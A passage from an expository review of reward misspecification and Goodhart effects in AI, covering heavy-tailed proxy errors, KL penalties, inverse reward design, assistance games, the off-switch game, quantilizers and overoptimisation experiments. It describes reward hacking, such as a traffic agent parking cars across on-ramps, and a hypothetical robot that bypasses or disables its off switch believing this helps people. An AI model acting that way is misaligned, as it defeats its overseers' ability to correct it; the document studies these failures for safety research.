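| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is greatest when all three options are equally good, and in that case the choice between them makes no difference. A disappointing result is therefore poor evidence that somebody chose badly.

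The ranking itself needs correcting if some options have larger errors than others. Suppose one programme is worth 1 and the machine measures it perfectly, while 1,000 others are worth nothing and have measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among the worthless programmes averages 3.24, so the machine almost always picks one of them. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that choosing the highest observed value can do worse than the best rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even if the errors average zero. It proposes subtracting an amount from each score that depends on that option's error distribution. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a simple version that subtracts a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. If the machine subtracts four standard deviations in this example,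 it picks the good programme more than 99.9% of the time.

In a welfare machine, the penalty would keep programmes for people whose happiness is hard to measure from taking too many of the top places in the ranking by luck, but those people would tend to lose out even when a programme for them really was the best.

### When extreme errors are too common

The reassuring results for random error depend on extreme errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so very large values occasionally occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a machine that selects options scoring above a threshold, as that threshold keeps rising. They assume the error is independent of true value. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value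 of the selected options grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value eventually returns to the average of all options, the same as with no selection.

An option can get a very high score because its true value is high, because its error is large, or through some of each. If errors are normally distributed, a very high score comes far more often from a fairly good option with a fairly large error than from an ordinary option with an enormous error, so the score is still evidence of quality. If errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most often comes from a single enormous error, which is as likely to affect a bad option as a good one.

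The table shows how large this effect can be by comparing two scores for options whose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One score has normal errors, and the other has errors that exceed any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 0.87, so both scores have a correlation of 0.76 with true value.

| Options selected | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
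|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.33 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 2.01 | 0.74 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.55 | 0.31 |
| Top one in a million | 3.74 | 0.03 |

The two scores are almost equally useful for picking the top tenth. Under strong selection, one works well and the other is worthless, and the correlation does not show this difference.

Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard in training language models. Developers often train a reward model on human judgements and then train a language model to score highly on it. They penalise KL divergence from the starting model, hoping to keep the language model near the behaviour for which the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's reward is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from error while true value has a light tail, that policy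 is essentially no better than the starting model.

A rare change in behaviour adds little to a KL penalty, even if the change is extreme. With the 1/x³ errors above, for instance, the starting model would produce an output with an error above 10,000 one time in 10¹². A policy that does so one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, has a KL divergence of only about 0.02, but its average reward is at least 10 higher.

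Existing reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested a small and a medium-sized reward model on tens of thousands of token sequences. The rewards mostly looked normal, although one set of random sequences gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence. However, they couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and results published in 2024 for only two models are weak evidence about later ones.

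Light tails don't guarantee success either, because errors may depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest this as the reason why experiments have found overoptimisation even though their own reward models looked light-tailed. They give an example in which true values are normal and the proxy is exact for every option worth less than −1 or more than 1. Options in between have normal errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to these middling options. However high the threshold, the expected true value approaches 1 and goes no further. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the middling options need the smallest errors to reach any given score.)

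Capping the reward removes its heavy tails, but true value may have a heavy tail too. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap. A capped welfare score would have the same fault if some policies could prevent or cause extreme amounts of suffering.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true reward designers must put into a proxy before a highly capable machine can safely maximise it. They assume that the machine knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

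They measure the information as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If the machine builds its proxy from a fixed-length message sent by the designers, the message must contain at least this many bits. The theorem also depends on attainability, the highest probability with which a machine that knows the environment could bring about an outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

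Let v be the safety threshold and a the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Let q be a baseline, equal to the average true reward when the machine maximises an unrelated objective plus half the standard deviation of that reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the machine is to achieve at least v on average, then

mutual information ≥ (1/a) × D

where D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

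The simplest case shows where the two factors come from. A fraction q of outcomes is safe and the rest are unsafe. The outcomes are divided at random into 1/a piles. The environment makes just one pile attainable, and the designers have to write the proxy before they know which. The machine then chooses the outcome in that pile with the highest proxy score, so the proxy must give a safe outcome the highest score in enough piles to reach the threshold. Raising the chance of a safe choice in one pile from q to v takes at least D bits. Knowledge about one pile doesn't help with another, so the total is at least D times the number of piles.

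Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and attainability is one in a million. D is then 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. A person who chooses between two options conveys at most one bit, so at one choice a minute, 2.3 million bits would take almost 20 years of full-time work. A company could easily spread that work over a large team, so the minimum isn't prohibitive, though meeting it wouldn't guarantee safety.

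| Threshold | Baseline | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10⁶ | 0.29 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10⁶ | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10⁹ | 290 megabytes |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 290,000 terabytes |

The requirement increases only about fourfold when the baseline is made ten thousand times smaller, but a thousandfold when outcomes are made a thousand times less attainable. It is therefore astronomical only if outcomes are extremely hard to attain or the baseline is so close to zero that even its logarithm is enormous in magnitude.

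Marklund and colleagues argue that both could apply to a coding agent that runs an energy grid. In that example, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But identifying a safe record can take far less information than writing it out. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about 6.6 bits are enough to identify a safe one, however long its record. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That may be plausible if nearly every attainable record is worthless, but it is a strong assumption about the world.

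The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the value of one gives no information about another. People's preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who objects to one blackout will probably object to another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and values are independent between groups. The relevant quantity is then the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

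The requirement depends heavily on whether outcomes become attainable together or independently. If a million outcomes each have a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and they all become attainable together, the chance that at least one is attainable is still one in a million and the requirement stays at 2.3 million bits. If each is attainable independently, that chance is 63% and the requirement falls below 4 bits. Real cases presumably fall somewhere between. It would be almost impossible to reproduce the exact logs of one day at a power company, but engineers routinely keep the lights on, which is compatible with a vast number of different logs.

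Two further assumptions raise the requirement: what people value is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and the designers fix the proxy without using any knowledge of the environment. In the example with piles, designers who knew which pile was attainable would need at least 2.3 bits instead of 2.3 million. A machine that could ask them later might need similarly few bits.

W rests on the opposite assumption about how outcomes are related. If an outcome's value really were H − kS, and the designers had already defined happiness (H) and suffering (S) correctly, they could settle the value of every outcome by stating k to one part in a million, which takes about 20 bits. Nearly all the information would have to go into the definitions of H and S. A shared formula greatly reduces how much the designers must specify, but a mistake in one of its definitions can affect the value assigned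 to every outcome.

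## Theory: acting while the definition is still uncertain

In the results so far, the machine has a single proxy and treats it as correct. Designers who doubt their definition can instead give the machine several candidate definitions and a credence (a subjective probability) for each. The machine then chooses the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of the option's scores under the candidate definitions, weighted by their credences.

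Suppose the designers of a welfare machine have a credence of 0.6 that happiness is pleasant sensation and 0.4 that it is life satisfaction. Option X is a drug that keeps people euphoric but wrecks their plans. Option Y is an ordinary health programme. Option Z is a demanding education scheme that nobody enjoys.

| Option | Value if happiness is sensation | Value if happiness is satisfaction | Expected value |
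|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 9 | 3.6 |

A machine that used only the more likely definition would pick X. But Y has the higher expected value across both definitions. It is decent under both, though not the best under either.

If the machine could first ask which definition is right and be sure of the answer, it would pick X or Z accordingly, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. If asking reduces this by 1, the result is 8.6, more than twice the value of choosing Y straight away. Asking is only better than choosing Y if the answers are fairly reliable. If they are right 90% of the time, the expected value after the same reduction is 6.84. At 70% it is 3.68, and the machine does better to choose Y without asking.

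### What averaging can and can't fix

If the machine can't learn anything more, averaging over the possible rewards just gives it another fixed proxy. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that such a machine behaves exactly as it would if its designers replaced the distribution over rewards with the average reward. The theorems about fixed proxies therefore apply to the average too.

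The average can still be a much better proxy than any one candidate. Suppose the machine in Neth's happiness-and-beauty example assigns some credence to beauty counting as much as happiness, and the rest to beauty not counting at all. It then maximises happiness plus beauty, with beauty weighted by the first credence.

| Credence that beauty counts | Final true utility | Efficiency from (2, 2) | Efficiency from (3, 3) |
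|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 9% | −272% |
| 0.1 | 5.05 | 40% | −148% |
| 0.25 | 6.00 | 76% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.47 | 94% | 74% |

Even a credence of 0.1 recovers a good part of the loss, because the machine now weighs the loss of beauty against what it gains. Below about 0.05 the doubt has no effect, and beauty still goes to zero. These figures also depend on the curved frontier in Neth's example. On a straight frontier, a small credence in beauty would change nothing until it grew large enough to switch the choice from one extreme to the other.

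The expected values also depend on the units of each definition. If we divide every satisfaction score by ten, satisfaction still ranks the options in the same order, but the expected values become 5.2 for X, 2.56 for Y and 0.36 for Z, so the drug, X, now has the highest. The definitions don't determine how many units of one equal a unit of the other. Y has the highest expected value only if we multiply the satisfaction scores by a number between about 0.38 and 1.2.

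The exchange rate in W = H − kS has the same problem. Suppose the designers think k is equally likely to be 1 or 10. Averaging the formula over both values gives H − 5.5S. They could equally have written the formula as H/k − S, which ranks policies identically for any given k. Averaging that version gives 0.55H − S, an exchange rate of about 1.8. A policy that adds three units of happiness and one of suffering lowers the first average but raises the second, although the designers' beliefs about k are the same in both. They also need to judge how the stakes under the two rates compare.

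The hedge can also fail if the true definition isn't among the candidates. Suppose people really value running their own lives, and by that standard X is worth −5, Y is worth −30 and Z is worth 2. The machine still picks Y, the worst of the three. More evidence won't correct this, because Bayesian updating never raises a credence that starts at zero. Asking whether happiness is sensation or satisfaction won't help either, because neither answer is right.

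### Treating the stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) derive the candidate definitions and their credences from the reward function the designer wrote. They treat this function as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

The paper's example is a robot that should reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer writes a reward for dirt, grass and the target, and doesn't think of lava. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive through lava if it meets any. The training environment contained no lava, so a reward that penalised lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour there, and the designer would have been equally happy with it. The written reward is therefore no evidence of how the designer values lava.

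The formal version assumes that

probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

where β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the written reward into a distribution over true rewards. Computing this exactly is intractable when there are many possible rewards, because each one requires the solution of a planning problem. One approximation has the robot work out how the written reward would make it behave in training, pretend that it has watched an expert behave that way β times, and infer the expert's goals.

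The robot plans for the worst case, because maximising the average reward would discard this information about uncertainty. It samples possible rewards from the distribution and chooses the route whose lowest score under those samples is highest. In the welfare example, the lowest scores are −20 for X, 4 for Y and 0 for Z, so this rule also picks Y.

Worst-case planning has its own weakness, because its choices depend on where each definition puts its zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if scores are measured relative to one option, the robot chooses that option unless another beats it under every sampled reward. For example, measured relative to X, the worst scores are 0 for X, −6 for Y and −10 for Z, so the robot chooses X. Measured relative to Z, it chooses Z. One advantage of using the robot's starting position as the reference point is that a very uncertain robot tends to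 stay where it is. In their trials, using the average features of the training environment as the reference point worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors whose readings agreed throughout training, but lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. Robots that used inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The gains were smaller when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake a lava square for the target before the method could account for any uncertainty about that square.

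The experiments used small simulated worlds, and no human designer took part. The method also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue colour values, where probably no weighted sum of the three represents what the designer wants. A cautious robot will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the method and describes the aim of the risk-averse step as keeping to actions whose reward varies little across the sampled candidates.

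### Learning from people while acting

An assistance game makes such questions part of the machine's task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs. The payoff depends on a parameter that describes what the human wants and that only the human knows. Because the robot gains only when the human does, it has a reason to ask when the benefit of the answer exceeds the loss from asking, as in the calculation that gave 8.6. The human has a reason to act informatively, perhaps by demonstrating a task more slowly and clearly than they would if alone.

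This also relaxes the specification-complexity theorem's assumption that designers fix the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest continually learning preferences as a possible remedy. Designers could give feedback as they watch the machine act, and the machine could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn some of what people want directly from its surroundings.

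Assistance games are hard to solve computationally because the robot must plan over its beliefs about the human's goal as well as over states of the world, and the number of possible beliefs grows quickly. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies had used about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, in small grid worlds with artificial goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A robot that could ask only yes-or-no questions would need about 1,330 answers in the worst case to identify the goal with certainty, so it has to learn mostly from what the human does.

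Two papers from July 2026 show what can be done without solving the general problem. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone, even after a large theoretical reduction in the computation required. It gives exact solutions that are fast enough when a single time step can resolve all the robot's uncertainty. A welfare machine is unlikely to meet that condition, because one exchange won't be enough for it to learn what people mean by a good life.

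*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Its algorithms run efficiently and, over many rounds, achieve close to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. This limit applies to guarantees that cover all cases, and an algorithm may do much better in many particular cases.

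W concerns many people, whose payoffs differ. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, consider a robot that maximises the sum of several people's payoffs after watching each of them choose. Someone who slightly prefers a park to a library can then gain by behaving as though the library were worthless. Impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such games, so there is no general way to remove the incentive to mislead. But people who mislead the robot give up some of their own payoff if they have to live with the choices they make while it watches, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how far that loss keeps people honest. It would deter few people if the loss were small and the robot's later decisions affected everyone for decades.

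### The off switch

Uncertainty might also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. In the off-switch game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how much its plan is worth to them.

Suppose the plan is X from the welfare example, worth either 10 or −20. A human who knows the plan's value and decides accordingly will allow it only if it is worth 10.

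| Robot's credence that X is worth 10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the human never errs | Human error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove the general result behind the third column. If the human always decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The robot's gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected harm avoided when the human stops a bad plan and the expected benefit when the human approves a good one. With a credence of 0.6 that the plan is good, these are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the gain is 6.

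The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about the plan. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would give a mixture of acting and being off, and a mixture can't beat the better of the two. For a robot whose belief about the plan's value is normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

gain from waiting = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

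where responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to approve the plan when its value rises slightly. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the second with its confidence that it already knows the right choice. They mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which has good reason not to offer its passenger an off switch.

In a version where the robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants, it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the real uncertainty. Extra doubt makes the robot more willing to wait but less useful, so designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible. Its usefulness falls faster with extra doubt when it has more actions to choose from.

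Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) lists a machine's willingness to be switched off among the assumptions that might fail. The bottom row of the table shows one way it could fail. As the robot learns, its credence rises and it tolerates fewer human errors. Suppose it is 99% sure that X is worth 10 and expects people to decide wrongly 5% of the time. It calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth about 9.4, so it acts. If X is really worth −50 by a definition that was never among the robot's candidates, people would have stopped it, and it has bypassed them in the belief that this was for their benefit. The theorem's guarantee is relative to the robot's own beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this easier to see by treating the plan's value as a random draw from a probability distribution known to both players. If that distribution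 is wrong, so is the robot's calculation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues partially answer this by pointing out that even a robot that knew exactly what people value could lack some fact about the world that people have, so it would still have a reason to listen to them. They also conclude that designers must represent the robot's uncertainty accurately. That is sound advice, but it requires a good estimate of how wrong the definition might be, which is hard to get for the same reasons that the definition is.

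The paper acknowledges another gap in its model, which is that the human's decision is the only source of information about the plan. A robot that could learn in other ways might disable the switch, investigate for itself, and only then decide whether to carry on.

### Pursuing the proxy less hard

Another family of methods keeps the proxy but limits how strongly it is optimised. Jessica Taylor proposed one of these, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts from a base policy that people consider reasonably safe, such as imitating what a competent person might do. It ranks the base policy's actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely the base policy was to take each action.

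No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. If costs are never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base policy) / q

If the base policy causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% does so at most one time in 10,000. The bound holds for any proxy, however badly defined, which is the method's main attraction.

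We can try it on the earlier example of a million states with true values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, plus one worthless state that the proxy scores highest. Here the base policy chooses among all the states at random.

| Fraction q | Chance of picking the wrongly scored state | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.855 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.895 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.899 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.891 |
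| 0.001% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Top state only | 100% | 0 |

A wide range of values for q works well here because there is only one bad state and its harm is limited. The choice of q would matter much more with the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, where strong selection did far worse than mild selection.

A quantilizer with q = 1% can't find a plan that the base policy would never try, so it would be of little use for solving problems that no person knows how to solve. The bound's protection also weakens over a series of decisions. If a quantilizer makes ten choices with q = 10%, a particular sequence of choices can be 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy.

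The KL penalty that developers use in training language models also holds a machine near a base policy. The machine maximises λ × expected proxy score − divergence. Marklund and colleagues show that exactly one policy does this, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to

(base policy's probability) × e^(λ × proxy score)

With a uniform base policy, this is the optimiser for which true value rose and then collapsed in the earlier table. The exponential has no upper limit like 1/q, so a very rare action can become many millions of times more likely if its score is extreme enough. The penalty can therefore fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

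Early stopping limits optimisation pressure by ending training before the proxy reaches its maximum. In the happiness-and-beauty world, the best time to stop would be when idle resources run out. Marklund and colleagues interpret both the penalty and early stopping as limits on how much the machine learns about its environment. Both also limit how much good the machine can do if the proxy is right.

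*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) applies soft maximisation to a different target, long-term human power. Soft maximisation means choosing better-scoring actions more often without always choosing the best. Every action's long-term score Q is negative, and the machine chooses each action with probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where a finite β keeps it from optimising fully. With β = 3, an action that scores −1 is eight times as likely as one that scores −2. The ratio is the same for scores of −10 and −20, so changing the units doesn't change the optimisation pressure. Under the exponential rule, multiplying all the scores by ten would increase that pressure tenfold.

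Heitzig and Potham's machine aims to increase human power, roughly the number of different goals each person could reach if they chose to. It does not estimate what people actually want. A person who can reliably reach any of k goals has a power of log₂ k, and goals they can reach less reliably count for less. The formula gives priority to people with little power. With one of the suggested settings, taking one person from one reachable goal to two adds a hundred times as much to the total as taking another from 100 to 200. This ratio applies before the formula transforms the total again.

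Making people's power the target avoids having to guess anyone's definition of happiness, and since reaching a goal is measured as a probability, nobody's goals can dominate by having enormous stakes. But power is still a proxy, because people can have many options and be miserable. Somebody also has to decide which possible goals to count. Heitzig and Potham claim only that the target might be safer than maximising utility directly.

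### The Goldilocks theorem

Each of these methods has a setting (q, λ, β or a stopping time) that controls how hard it optimises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove that some useful setting exists for the penalty method, even if the proxy contains almost no information about what people want. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

The base policy in the theorem chooses at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. Let V₀ be its expected true reward. Assume that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the policies it chooses among would sometimes do better than others in the real environment. Then for any information budget above zero, there is a proxy within the budget and a pressure λ above zero for which the machine's expected true reward is higher than V₀.

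To prove this, they build the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent random noise. Making η small enough brings the information below any budget. At zero pressure the machine simply follows the base policy and earns V₀. As the pressure begins to rise, the noise favours good and bad policies equally, while the trace of true reward slightly favours good ones. For small λ,

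gain ≈ λ × η × (average variance of true reward among the base policies)

All three factors are positive, so some small amount of pressure must help.

The gain may be tiny. If η is 0.01 and true rewards among the base policies have a standard deviation of 0.1, a λ of 1 adds about 0.0001, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1. The proof also assumes that the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward, which may not hold for a learned or hand-written proxy. If the errors favour harmful policies, even weak optimisation can lower the true reward.

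The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the right λ. It shows that expected true reward rises at first, but not where the rise ends or how steep the fall is afterwards. To find the peak, designers would have to measure true reward at different pressures, and they use proxies because true reward is so hard to measure. They could tune λ on cases where they can check the results, but the best setting may be different in the cases they can't check.

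### Changing the proxy, or stopping

If no fixed proxy is safe to maximise for long, one option Neth considers is to change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can work in their model if the proxy always tracks the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity (extra utility divided by extra cost) while everything else stays constant. The machine then trades what matters least per unit of resources for what matters most. When idle resources run out at (4, 2) in the happiness-and-beauty example, a little more happiness costs four times as much as a little more beauty, so the machine should trade happiness for beauty until the two are level. Under compactness, this process leads to the best attainable state.

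Neth doubts that anyone could carry it out. The designers would have to be able to measure every feature, because any of them might need tracking at some point, and know how much each contributes to true utility. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. They would also have to hold the untracked features constant, including ones they can't measure. He does accept that changing the proxy over time can sometimes avoid the failure. Requiring good results on several proxies at once can help too, but the set may still leave out something that nobody can measure.

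His more modest proposal, which he calls "chill optimization", is to maximise the best proxy available, stop if things start to get worse, and then look for a better proxy. People need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. This approach may never reach the best attainable state, and it can do some harm if true utility falls from the start, but it doesn't keep maximising a proxy that is making things worse. Neth finds it plausible for public policy. For AI, he notes that it relies on a working off switch, though he thinks ensuring this is probably easier than constructing the ideal proxy for every state of the world.

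Timing may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose the machine in the happiness-and-beauty world starts from (2, 2) and raises happiness by 0.1 a month.

| Months since the start | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 21 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 22 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 22.5 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Things improve for 20 months, and then nearly all the gains disappear in two and a half months. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, overseers who receive accurate reports three months late would see only good news until the damage was complete. Neth also warns that the effects of a proxy may be delayed, which would lengthen the time before overseers see the harm.

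Even prompt reports of a change in true utility may not show what caused it. Utility can fall because of a natural disaster or a hostile group while the machine is doing good, and stopping the machine would then make things worse. Utility can also rise for unrelated reasons while the machine does harm. To know when to stop the machine, people have to estimate what would have happened without it, which becomes harder as the machine affects more of the world and leaves less to compare with.

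## Controlled experiments with known targets

The theorems describe what can happen when a machine maximises a flawed proxy. Finding out what happens in a particular system requires measuring the true objective during training, which is usually impossible. Experimenters therefore choose a true objective themselves, hide it from the learner, and train the learner on a flawed proxy, scoring its behaviour on both throughout. The proxy may be a formula that is wrong in a known way, or a reward model trained on a limited sample of labels from the true objective.

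### Capability and sudden change

In an early study of this kind, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt put several types of misspecified reward into simulated environments. They varied the agent's capability by changing the size of its network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases, the agent abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour past a certain level of capability, and its true reward fell sharply.

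*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused one of these environments, a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with lower commuting time. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to park its cars across the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flows freely and the cars on the ramps never move.

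Suppose 90 cars are on the highway and 10 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 100 travel at 50 km/h. If the agent blocks the ramp, the 90 travel at 60 km/h and the 10 stand still, for an average of 54 km/h. Blocking the ramp raises the proxy, average speed, by 8%, even though the 10 blocked cars never reach their destinations.

One plausible reason for the abruptness is that a plan like this brings no benefit until the agent can both find it and carry it out. An agent that blocks the ramp clumsily might slow the highway too. Tests on weaker agents may therefore not reveal what a stronger one will do with the same proxy. Pan and colleagues proposed research on detecting aberrant policies directly and offered several simple detectors as a starting point.

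### Two curves for overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the full rise and fall of the true score as language models were optimised against a proxy. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

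They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured optimisation pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The gold score R followed a different curve for each method:

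Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the original model and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks as the model moves further away. In the reinforcement learning curve, α is the gold score at a distance of 1, and β again controls the later loss, which builds up more gradually because log d grows slowly. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues warn that it probably doesn't hold near the origin.

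Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that distance. The coefficients in this table are invented to show how the formulas behave.

| Method | α | β | KL divergence at the peak | Peak gold score | KL divergence when all the gain is gone |
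|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.125 | 16 | 2.0 | 64 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |

Halving β doubles the height of the best-of-n peak but raises the number of answers needed to reach it from about 150 per question to about 24 million. Best-of-n sampling therefore often stops short of the peak because it would need too many answers, a limit that reinforcement learning doesn't have.

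Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

One of their examples shows what happens to individual answers. The question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy is a small reward model with 12 million parameters. With ten answers to choose from, it picks "A sponge". With a hundred, it picks a sentence about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris. The proxy score rises from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score falls from 0.48 to −0.34. (Single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many.)

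### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, and nearly all the improvement came from a smaller β.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of the lost gain to random error in the proxy, which makes α smaller than the proxy's own rate of increase. But if errors were independent and normally distributed, the gold score could never fall as the proxy score rose, just as true value never fell when a machine compared more welfare programmes. Gao and colleagues think β mainly reflects optimisation moving the language model towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it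 helps.

More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The improvement seems to depend on the number of distinct comparisons, since training on 2,000 comparisons four times gave no better gold score than training on them once, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better one.

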